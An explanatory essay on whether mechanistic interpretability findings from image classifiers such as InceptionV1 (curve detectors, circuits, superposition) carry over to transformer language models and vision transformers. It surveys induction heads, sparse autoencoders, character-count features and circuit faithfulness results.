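# Whether interpretability findings from image models transfer to language models

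## Nanda's question and the image research behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs from the numbers inside it. A network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons, units whose activation is a single number. Weights set the strength of the connections from one layer's neurons to the next. Training finds the weights, so nobody writes the algorithm or knows in advance what it is. Much of the early work studied image classifiers, especially InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into categories. Chris Olah and colleagues did most of this early work, first at Google Brain and then at OpenAI. By 2023 most of the field had moved to language models, which generate text and almost always use a different architecture, the transformer.

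That year Neel Nanda, a researcher who works on language models, published a long list of open problems in the field, including a section on image models. He was not sure whether more work on image models was worth doing. He hoped eventually to understand a human-level AI system well enough to help align it, and he thought language models were far more likely than image classifiers to be at the core of such a system. He therefore guessed that, all else being equal, extra effort should go to language models. But he also saw reasons to study image models. It is hard to predict which architecture will matter, so the field benefits from studying more than one. The image results had also done a lot to persuade him that reverse engineering was possible at all, and very few people had followed them up. He added that "at least some insights transfer".

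Nanda was most interested in image work that could settle general questions. He asked how much of reverse engineering is specific to one architecture and would be wasted after a switch to another, and how far different models contain the same mechanisms, so that interpreting one makes the next easier. He also asked which techniques generalise and how multimodal models work, which bring images and text into a shared representation. Olah had already described a striking result on multimodal models in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. A neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, fires for the colour yellow, for a picture of the written word "yellow", and for the written words "lemon" and "banana".

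In July 2024 Nanda added a note calling the list fairly out of date and withdrawing it as a guide to what to work on. He gave the example that it lacked sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a large dictionary. His remark about transfer is still an opinion without much argument behind it, and testing it requires some detail about what the image researchers found.

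### Features, circuits and universality

The image work is organised around three claims, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents as deliberately speculative. The paper compares them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

The claim about features is that they are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations of a layer's *n* neurons form a vector **a**. A direction is another vector **v** of the same length, and the strength of the feature on a given input is the dot product **v**·**a**. If **v** has only one non-zero entry, the feature is a single neuron. Olah and colleagues mostly studied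 neurons, but they allowed for other directions from the start.

The claim about circuits is that the connections between features are understandable too. Each neuron in InceptionV1 takes a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before and replaces any negative result with zero. A researcher can interpret a weight of 0.3 only after learning which features it connects. If it runs from a wheel detector to a car detector, it means that wheels count as evidence for cars. A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them that carry out some computation. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to the code, which nobody can read without knowing what the variables hold.

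Universality is the claim that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues noted that circuits research could continue if the claim were false, but researchers would then have to pick a handful of important models to study and hope that those models did not change every year.

### The curve detectors

The best-studied example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. As a curve rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next one starts, so together they cover every orientation. The network developed these curve detectors even though it was trained only to label photographs correctly.

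InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is a grid of weights, here five by five, with one weight for each relative position. The layer before the curve detectors contains cruder curve detectors. In the grid that links a crude detector to a full one of the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve. The full detector fires when crude detectors respond to matching pieces of curve at each point along the arc. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they suppress the full detector. The next curve detector in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, and it means that an explanation of one neuron nearly explains the rest. They left a long tail of smaller weights unexplained.

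They gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Adjusting an image's pixels step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualization, reliably produces curves.
2. The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Artificial curves excite it only near that orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
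4. Rotating a photograph that excites one neuron shifts the response to its neighbour in the family.
5. The incoming weights amount to a sensible procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that draw on the detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights that a person sets by hand, following the same procedure, largely mimic the original neurons.

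The case is persuasive because these checks have different weaknesses. Feature visualization shows that curves cause the firing but reveals little about the response to ordinary photographs, which another check examines directly. Olah and colleagues conceded that even together the checks cannot exclude some rare second stimulus. None of the seven is specific to curves, so all of them might be usable elsewhere.

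Writing the circuit by hand is the most demanding test. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the algorithm from scratch and compared their artificial neurons with the natural ones on synthetic curves. The responses roughly matched across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and Olah thought it was probably the largest that researchers had carefully understood by 2021. He also said that one can replace part of a network with a hand-written circuit that imitates it.

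Nanda said the replacement mostly recovered the original performance, but he gave no percentage. He also listed as an open problem how much performance a hand-coded version could recover, for instance if it included colour. The hand-written neurons tolerated changes of colour and texture less well than the originals. The result is therefore good evidence that the researchers had found the core of the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they had found all of it.

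Later work has also changed the description of the family. The ten neurons leave gaps between the orientations they detect, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that fill them. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) recovers the whole family as one connected region in which orientation varies smoothly, without needing a separate detector for each range of orientations. A language model won't contain ten neurons for curves, but it could contain a continuous family of related features. Whether that counts as the same finding depends on which description of the curve detectors one starts from.

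Features in the higher layers of InceptionV1 are less geometric. For example, one four-layer circuit detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and then both feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They suspected that such recurring patterns, which they call motifs, might matter more in the long run than individual circuits. Motifs are also more plausible things to look for in a language model than individual image circuits, since taking a union of two cases doesn't require images.

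### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization of this neuron shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no subtle property that they share. Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for anyone trying to interpret circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations that can't be considered individually.

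The car circuit suggests where these neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a clean detector. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixing can't come from difficulty in telling cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues named the phenomenon superposition. The hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

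This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Suppose feature *i* has strength *x*ᵢ and a unit vector **v**ᵢ, and the activations are the sum of all the *x*ᵢ**v**ᵢ. Taking the dot product of the activations with **v**ⱼ then gives *x*ⱼ plus an error, the sum of *x*ᵢ(**v**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ) over all the other features. The error is small if few other features are active at once. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a photograph, so their features can share neurons with little error.

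In 2021 Olah described lack of room as one of several theories of why polysemantic neurons form, and said that nobody really knew the reason. Two years later, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) pointed to small artificial networks that pack five features into two dimensions when each feature is rarely active. He called the evidence that large models do the same suggestive. He also thought that whether the field is useful for safety might depend on solving the problem.

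### How good was the early evidence for universality?

The evidence that different image models learn the same features was thin. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Low-level features of this kind also turned up in InceptionV3, in networks trained on a different set of photographs, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. But Olah and colleagues had not compared models systematically, and they called their evidence "anecdotal".

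They wanted stronger evidence than earlier studies, which had shown that different networks develop highly correlated neurons. Neurons can correlate strongly while detecting different features, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would. They thought a convincing study would characterise several features carefully, find those same features in many models, and then show that the weights between them have the same structure in each model.

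By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview Olah was putting the claim more strongly, saying that networks with different architectures and training data learn the same weights between the same neurons. Perhaps they do, but *Zoom In* had not shown it, and the main new support he mentioned was that the early layers of CLIP resemble those of other vision models. Every one of these comparisons was between models that process images. A claim about "models and tasks" in general had evidence from one corner of the range, and from the layers where one would most expect agreement, since almost any system that has to recognise objects in photographs will have a use for edges and curves. *Zoom In* itself allows for an intermediate case, in which some lessons carry over between models and researchers have to learn others afresh. Nanda's remark about insights amounts to a bet on that case. (More systematic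 measurements of universality came later.)

### What would have to carry over

Nanda named several differences between InceptionV1 and a language model, each of which could keep a particular finding or method from transferring. One is that images are continuous inputs. Feature visualization depends on being able to change a pixel very slightly, see whether a neuron fires more, and repeat. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't be adjusted in such small steps.

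InceptionV1 also has no attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer's input, so image research had not explained them. It also has no residual stream, the running sum that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. A researcher can follow a circuit in InceptionV1 from one layer to the next, but the residual stream can connect distant layers of a transformer directly. If an early layer writes to the stream through a matrix *W*₁ and a much later layer reads from it through a matrix *W*₂, the product *W*₂*W*₁ acts as a set of weights between them, however many layers lie in between. Olah considered attention heads and the residual stream the two deep architectural differences, and added that transformers show a lot more superposition than vision models do.

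The last difference on Nanda's list is the task. InceptionV1 classifies images, and its training labels include around a hundred dog breeds, which explains why it has so many dog neurons. A language model generates text, and researchers have no fixed list of labels from which to predict what its features are for.

When 80,000 Hours asked whether the approach would extend to language, Olah said it was hard to know before trying. He was optimistic and saw no fundamental obstacle. But he had only just begun working on language models, and he thought scepticism was reasonable until someone had shown that the approach worked on them. His main worry was size, since the curve circuit has 50,000 parameters and the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

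Whether any of this transfers depends on whether we mean a concept (such as feature, circuit or superposition), a method (such as feature visualization or reading an algorithm off the weights), or a particular finding (such as that a network builds detectors in rotated families). One can transfer without the others. Superposition might describe language models well even if every technique from the image work failed on them, and a technique might work well on language models but find nothing that resembles InceptionV1.

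Methods, findings and concepts also need different evidence. A method transfers if it gives correct answers on the new kind of model, which people can test. For a particular finding, someone has to look for the same structure in the new model, or say precisely what would count as an analogue of it. Concepts are the easiest to carry over, but also the most likely to reveal little about the new model when they do. Olah admitted in 2023 that he had no compelling definition of a feature, and any network has features if the definition is loose enough.

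Comparing InceptionV1 with a language model also changes several things at once. The architecture goes from convolutional network to transformer and the data from images to text, while the task and usually the size change too. If curve-style circuits are absent from the language model, we can't tell from this comparison whether attention heads or text is the reason. Finding something in both models is more impressive because it has survived all the changes together, but we still don't know which changes would have been enough to remove it on their own.

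Vision transformers help separate the effects of data from those of architecture. They read an image as a sequence of patches, so they share their type of data with InceptionV1 and much of their architecture with language models. If curve detectors form in them too, then curve detectors do not depend on convolution. If a technique from language models fails on them, the images are a more likely cause than the attention heads. Nanda put vision transformers on his list for roughly this purpose, and suggested combining techniques from both kinds of research to see which ones fail.

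## What happened when the image approach was tried on language models

By the end of 2021 Olah was working at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and a group there had started studying how small language models work internally. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wanted to do for language models what the earlier project had done for InceptionV1. They concluded that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought". They started with transformers that had at most two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers, which are the layers of ordinary neurons.

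### Circuits without neurons

Neurons are a natural place to start in InceptionV1 because the network treats each one separately, setting its activation to zero if it is negative. A language model's residual stream has no such step, since layers only write to it and read from it through matrices such as *W*₁ and *W*₂. Replacing these with *RW*₁ and *W*₂*R*⁻¹, where *R* is any rotation, leaves the product *W*₂*W*₁ unchanged. Doing this throughout the model changes the numbers in the stream but not the outputs. The stream therefore has no preferred axes, and there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. Researchers could still study the products of matrices, which don't depend on the choice of axes.

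Attention heads also needed a new method of analysis. Let *x*ᵢ be the residual stream at position *i*. A head gives each earlier position *j* a score, *x*ᵢᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*x*ⱼ, and turns the scores into weights *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. It then adds *W*_O*W*_V Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ to the stream at position *i*. *W*_Q and *W*_K determine which positions the head reads from, and *W*_O and *W*_V determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues found that they could analyse the two pairs separately.

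One principle from the image work still applied, which is that a weight makes sense only once we know what it connects. The weights studied in InceptionV1 connected neurons, so for these small transformers the researchers multiplied the matrices together until the result connected tokens to tokens. The result is readable but huge. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what a single head copies has around 2.5 billion entries.

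The main discovery was the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the name "Dursley" appears as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" later appears again. A head in the first layer has already recorded at each position which token came before it, so the position of "urs" stores the information that "D" came before. At the new "D", the induction head in the second layer compares the current token with those records and finds the match at "urs". It copies "urs" forward, making it more likely to be the next token. The same process then produces "ley".

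The researchers tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which does not help. The heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also supported the account, since the matrices for matching and for copying both had the mostly positive eigenvalues that those jobs require. Work on the curve detectors had used much the same style of argument, reading a hypothesis off the weights and then checking it on artificial inputs, so the method transferred, at least to models this small.

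The induction head has no counterpart in InceptionV1. A convolutional filter combines information from fixed relative positions, whereas an induction head takes it from wherever the earlier match is. Elhage and colleagues also saw induction heads built in the same basic way in large models. But feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they apply a non-linear function between their matrices, so multiplying matrices does not work across them. To get further, researchers had to understand the neurons in these layers.

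### Neurons as units of explanation

Neurons were a worse starting point in language models than in InceptionV1. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that polysemanticity seemed "especially severe" in language models. Despite a lot of effort, they had understood almost nothing in the first feed-forward layer of any normal model, so they tried changing the model to make its neurons easier to interpret.

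The new activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's weighted input into its activation, multiplies a layer's vector by its own softmax. The softmax assigns the entries positive shares that add up to one, with the largest entries getting most of the total. Applied to (4, 1, 4, 1), the function gives roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that sits on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost intact, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates an incentive during training to give features their own neurons.

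To measure the effect, three of the researchers judged 600 neurons from models of five sizes, without knowing which neurons came from models with the new function. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at text snippets on which it fired strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The new function raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

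The neurons that were easier to interpret gave researchers an early idea of what different layers do. Some early neurons respond to a token in one context, such as "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans text. A neuron in the middle layers fires on numbers only when they are counts of people. Late neurons help to spell words, for example by making "rag" more likely after "st" in "stragglers". Knowing roughly what to expect at each depth had also been useful in studying the image classifier InceptionV1.

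On its own, the new function made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a normalisation step, which rescales each vector of activations and so enlarges the small ones again. When they examined the neurons after this step, they found many more weak firings that did not fit the neurons' apparent meanings. The model still seemed to be storing other features in the small activations, where someone reading only the clean neurons would miss them. The researchers later grew more pessimistic about the 35% and 60% figures because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly.

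The model's performance fell when it could no longer spread features across neurons and recovered when it could again, so the experiment is more useful as evidence for superposition than as a way to remove it.

### Three features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues had proposed superposition to explain why car features turned up in InceptionV1's dog neurons, but nobody had clearly shown a network doing it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to check. It compresses a list of feature strengths *x* into fewer dimensions with a matrix *W*, and then tries to recover the list as

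*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*),

where *b* is a vector of constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W* is the direction that stores one feature.

A network with *b* = 0 can represent three features in two dimensions using directions of length one, 120 degrees apart. Every diagonal entry of *W*ᵀ*W* is then 1, and every other entry is −½, the cosine of 120 degrees. If only the first feature is active, *x* = (1, 0, 0) and *W*ᵀ*Wx* = (1, −½, −½). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If the first two features are active, the product is (½, ½, −1) and the network returns (½, ½, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel out and the network returns (0, 0, 0).

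How well this arrangement works depends on how often the features occur. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, independently of the others. If each is active a tenth of the time, the triangle has an average squared error of 0.0165, compared with 0.1 for dropping one feature. If each is active half the time, the triangle does slightly worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.5. The non-linear step is essential because without it, the two −½ terms would cause errors even when only one feature was active.

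This is a reason to expect more superposition in language models, since many of the things they represent are very rare. Most tokens have nothing to do with any particular minor public figure, or with the Afrikaans use of "die". It also fits InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, whose features are more specific. But researchers already knew both facts when they built the toy model, so the agreement is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the toy model's basic results. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise to real networks, but were much less sure that the neat geometry would.

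Superposition is probably the clearest case of a concept that transferred. It began as a guess about an image model and became the main explanation for the hardest problem in interpreting language models.

### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If the network stores features in overlapping directions, one could try to find those directions after training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this with a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a layer's activation vector **a** as

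**a** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ,

where each **d**ᵢ is a direction in a learned dictionary, *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant vector. An encoder computes each *f*ᵢ with a weighted sum followed by ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total of the *f*ᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero.

The triangle shows why this can work. When features are rare, most active points in the two-dimensional space lie along one of three rays. Two directions at right angles could also describe every point, but many points would require both. A dictionary with one entry per ray describes most points with a single entry, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The autoencoder can therefore find more directions than the space has dimensions, provided that few features are active together.

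Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable, and that some features had specific effects on the output but did not correspond to any single neuron.

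By then the researchers had given up on designing models whose neurons have one meaning each. Suppose four features are equally common, exactly one is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the model must guess among three tokens whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for the first two features, the model must always guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The lower loss pushes training toward the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. A polysemantic neuron in a language or image model is therefore not by itself proof of superposition.

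Doubts about sparse autoencoders go back to the same paper. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working and found none that was satisfactory. They also left open whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

Reading circuits from the weights between the recovered features is also difficult. Because the directions overlap, the weights include connections between unrelated features, like the −½ entries in the triangle. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general. Avoiding them was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which trace how features affected the output on one particular prompt. Few features are active on any one prompt, so most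 of the spurious connections have no effect on it. But the curve circuit was impressive largely because a single reading of the weights explained the response to any image, and attribution graphs give up that generality.

### Why text is hard to visualize

Feature visualization was harder to apply to language models because tokens can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can. A language model turns each token into a vector, so researchers can compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to that vector most increases a neuron's activation. However, a small step along the gradient usually lands between the vectors for real tokens, at a point that corresponds to no text. Rounding to the nearest token may undo the increase in activation.

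The alternative is to search through real tokens. A 20-token prompt has about a million possible single swaps when the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens, so the search uses gradients to pick promising ones. If *g* is the gradient at one position, replacing a token vector *e* with *e*′ should change the activation by roughly *g*·(*e*′ − *e*). This estimate is reliable for small changes, but swapping one word for another is often a large change, so the search has to run the model on each promising candidate. Even a successful search may end in gibberish that strongly activates the neuron. Rewarding fluency as well makes the text more readable but lowers the activation.

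Much of the language work has relied instead on real text that activates a neuron or feature, as in the blinded test of the new activation function. This loses one advantage of feature visualization, because real text has many correlated properties and doesn't show which of them caused the activation. Researchers can still check causes by constructing inputs, as with the repeated random tokens, or by changing an activation inside the model and observing the effect on the output. These checks partly make up for the loss of feature visualization.

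### Counting characters

The closest parallel to a particular finding from InceptionV1 comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, predicts when to start a new line. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, though its tokens come with no character counts. The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of 10 million features, and found ten features that each cover part of the range of counts. For instance, one fires at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65. As the line gets longer, one feature fades out while the next comes in.

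The ten features approximate a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those dimensions, the averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve. Swapping in the average for a different count changed whether the model started a new line, so the model uses this representation.

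The model uses attention heads to compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width. It represents counts and widths along similar curves, and one head's matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several such heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

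Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to construct an illusion. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" mark positions, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted the attention of those heads and disrupted the prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

They make the comparison with InceptionV1 themselves, calling the features "quite analogous" to curve detectors. In both models, a family of overlapping detectors covers a continuous variable, which is orientation in InceptionV1 and character count in the language model. In the language model, nearby counts have similar directions, more distant counts have opposed directions, and counts further away again have somewhat similar ones. Gorton observed the same kind of ripple in the curve detectors, after Olah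 had predicted it.

This is good evidence that a general pattern recurs, but geometry may explain most of it. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve too. Perhaps any system that has to fit many ordered values into a few dimensions, while keeping them distinguishable, will form a similar shape. The researchers also draw a parallel with place cells in mice, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

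The computations behind the two families are quite different. A curve detector adds up evidence from pieces of curve at fixed positions. The character count comes from several attention heads, which estimate the length of the text since the last line break and each contribute part of the curve that represents the count. The count features also respond to wider ranges as the count grows, whereas orientation is circular and has no largest value. The idea of a feature family transferred to language models, along with some of its geometry, but the circuit did not.

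The detailed evidence also comes from one model, Haiku, and one task, line breaking. The researchers published attribution graphs for line breaking in two smaller open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. Others can build on these graphs, but a graph for one prompt provides much less evidence than the full analysis of Haiku. Character count is unusually easy to study because anyone can calculate its true value. Mapping a curve for something like tone or intention is much harder.

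The study found both benefits and drawbacks to sparse dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work without them and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. But the dictionary split one curve into ten pieces with many interactions between them. They call this a "complexity tax", and in this case they needed a lot of manual work to get the simpler description.

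These difficulties are part of the background to a change in the field's aims. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team that includes Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards directly solving problems relevant to safety. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's reasons include an urgent need to monitor and investigate current models, so the decision does not simply mean that the original programme failed.

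The successes also don't prove that image and language models work alike. Olah co-wrote all the Anthropic studies from the induction heads to the character counts. The people who had developed the ideas of features, superposition and feature families on InceptionV1 often went looking for them in language models, so it is less surprising that they found them useful. An idea can also be useful for studying both kinds of model even if they work differently. In the toy model, superposition is worthwhile for any network with enough rare features, whatever those features are and however the network computes them. Two models could both meet this condition without sharing any features or circuits.

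## What language-model tools find in image models

Researchers can also apply tools built for language models to image models. Using the same tool on both kinds of model makes the results easier to interpret. If sparse autoencoders recover meaningful features from photographs as well as from text, then their success doesn't depend on anything peculiar to language. This would support the generality of the method, but it would be weaker evidence that the models are alike, because a sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary of sparse features whatever data it receives. The best tests therefore check the features against something outside the autoencoder.

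### Back to InceptionV1

Researchers can check sparse autoencoders against InceptionV1 because they already knew its curve detectors well. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested the resulting features on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes, as the original researchers had done with neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled the gaps between them. These results are good evidence for the method because nothing in the autoencoders' training refers to curves.

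The autoencoders also split some confusing neurons into separate features. The original researchers could not categorise one neuron in the second layer, and Gorton's dictionary divides it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and more complex textures. Another neuron, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, splits into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

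A "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split less cleanly. It decomposed mainly into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties on activity. As the penalty rose, the third feature got weaker and the two single-curve features got stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, because a heavier penalty should favour the combined feature if the two curves usually appeared together. The penalty for describing two perpendicular unit vectors is √2 with one entry and 2 with two entries.

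Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples without counting how many neurons split cleanly. InceptionV1 divides some layers into branches with different filter sizes. Gorton also trained on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one, but later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches. The original dictionaries must therefore have missed part of what these layers represent.

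### Features in vision transformers

Vision transformers are closer to language models in architecture. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied three of them in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*: one trained on labelled photographs, CLIP's image encoder, and DINOv2, which was trained on photographs without labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, keeping only the *k* strongest features for each input, and annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

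To test whether the features were easier to understand than neurons, the researchers rated a mix of both without knowing which was which. They scored 640 examples per layer as 1, 0.5 or 0 for interpretability. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings, in case the researchers' experience had biased their own. Both groups rated the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer.

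However, the "neurons" in this comparison seem to be single coordinates of the residual stream, where the researchers trained their autoencoders. Because the residual stream has no preferred axes, these coordinates are easier to beat than the neurons of InceptionV1, many of which were already interpretable.

How the researchers displayed the features also mattered. Most work on images shows the whole photographs that activate a feature most strongly, and many early features look meaningless that way. They became consistently interpretable when Kim and colleagues also marked the patch that caused the activation. For example, one feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner isn't split between patches. A convolutional network slides its filters across the image instead of dividing it into a grid of patches, so here the architecture changed the feature even though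 the data stayed the same.

Deeper layers contain more abstract features, such as one for the foreheads of various animals. The general progression from colours and lines to objects resembles the one in convolutional networks.

Kim and colleagues also looked for two kinds of feature known from earlier research. In an early layer they found curve detectors that each prefer one angle and together cover all of them. Curve detectors therefore don't depend on convolution, and seem to result from the data that the transformer shares with convolutional models. Using a procedure that Voita and colleagues had developed for language models, they also found position detectors. These are early features that fire only in certain rows, columns or patches of the image and together cover all of it. The position detectors are less surprising than the curve detectors, because image and language transformers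 share an architecture that adds information about position to the inputs.

### From features to circuits

Kim and colleagues then connected the features into circuits. Suppose *u* is a feature in one layer, *d* is a feature in the next, and *m* is the model's score for the correct class minus its average score for all classes. They estimate the importance of the connection as

*I*(*u* → *d*) = (∂*m*/∂*d*) · (∂*d*/∂*u*) · (*u* − *u*₀),

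where *u*₀ is the median activation of *u*. If raising *d* by one unit raises the score by 2, raising *u* by one unit raises *d* by 0.5, and *u* is 3 units above its median, then the connection has an importance of 3. The method picks the *k* most important features in the last layer, then the *k* features in the layer before with the most important connections to those, and continues back to the start.

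This kind of analysis had to change for images. Studies of language circuits usually use short prompts, but a vision transformer splits one image into hundreds of patches. Treating every feature at every patch separately would make the circuits huge, so the researchers averaged each feature over the patches. This averaging and a more efficient way of computing gradients made the calculation about 200 times faster. Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy, so the researchers adapted an existing technique to correct them. They also traced connections through the residual stream without representing the attention heads.

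They measured how much of the model's behaviour a circuit accounts for with a quantity called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty)).

If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit scores 2 and the chosen circuit scores 8, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. The table gives average results for 1,500 photographs, in percent.

| Circuit | Labelled photographs | DINOv2 | CLIP |
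|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen at random | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons, before gradient correction | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, chosen at random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, before gradient correction | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features, full method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Features do much better than neurons in all three models, but the gradient correction accounts for a good part of the final figures. The language-model method transferred, though it had to be modified before it worked well.

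The 94.1% is also an average over circuits of different sizes, not the score of the small, readable diagrams, which have three features per layer. In one of these, the model recognises a Granny Smith apple by detecting green in the early layers, then round shapes, then round fruit, then the apple. A circuit can also reproduce the right score without matching the steps inside the model. To check the steps, the researchers removed a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. The later features lost about 54% of their activation on average, compared with 31–36% in random circuits. So the connections are partly real, but this result is much less impressive than the faithfulness scores.

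The averaging over patches matters most for the comparison with InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues traced a circuit in which colour contrasts feed a line detector, which helps to form a curve detector, and they call it mechanistically similar to InceptionV1's curve circuit. The features do appear in the same order. But the original explanation was convincing because the positive weights lay along the arc of the curve, and averaging over patches discards this layout. The circuit therefore shows that the transformer builds curves out of lines, but not that it arranges the lines in the same way.

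Leaving out the attention heads also makes it harder to compare image and language models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures the roles of attention and feed-forward layers only indirectly. Induction heads, the clearest circuit found in language models, consist of attention heads, so this kind of method would not reveal a visual equivalent even if one existed.

### Are vision transformers more polysemantic?

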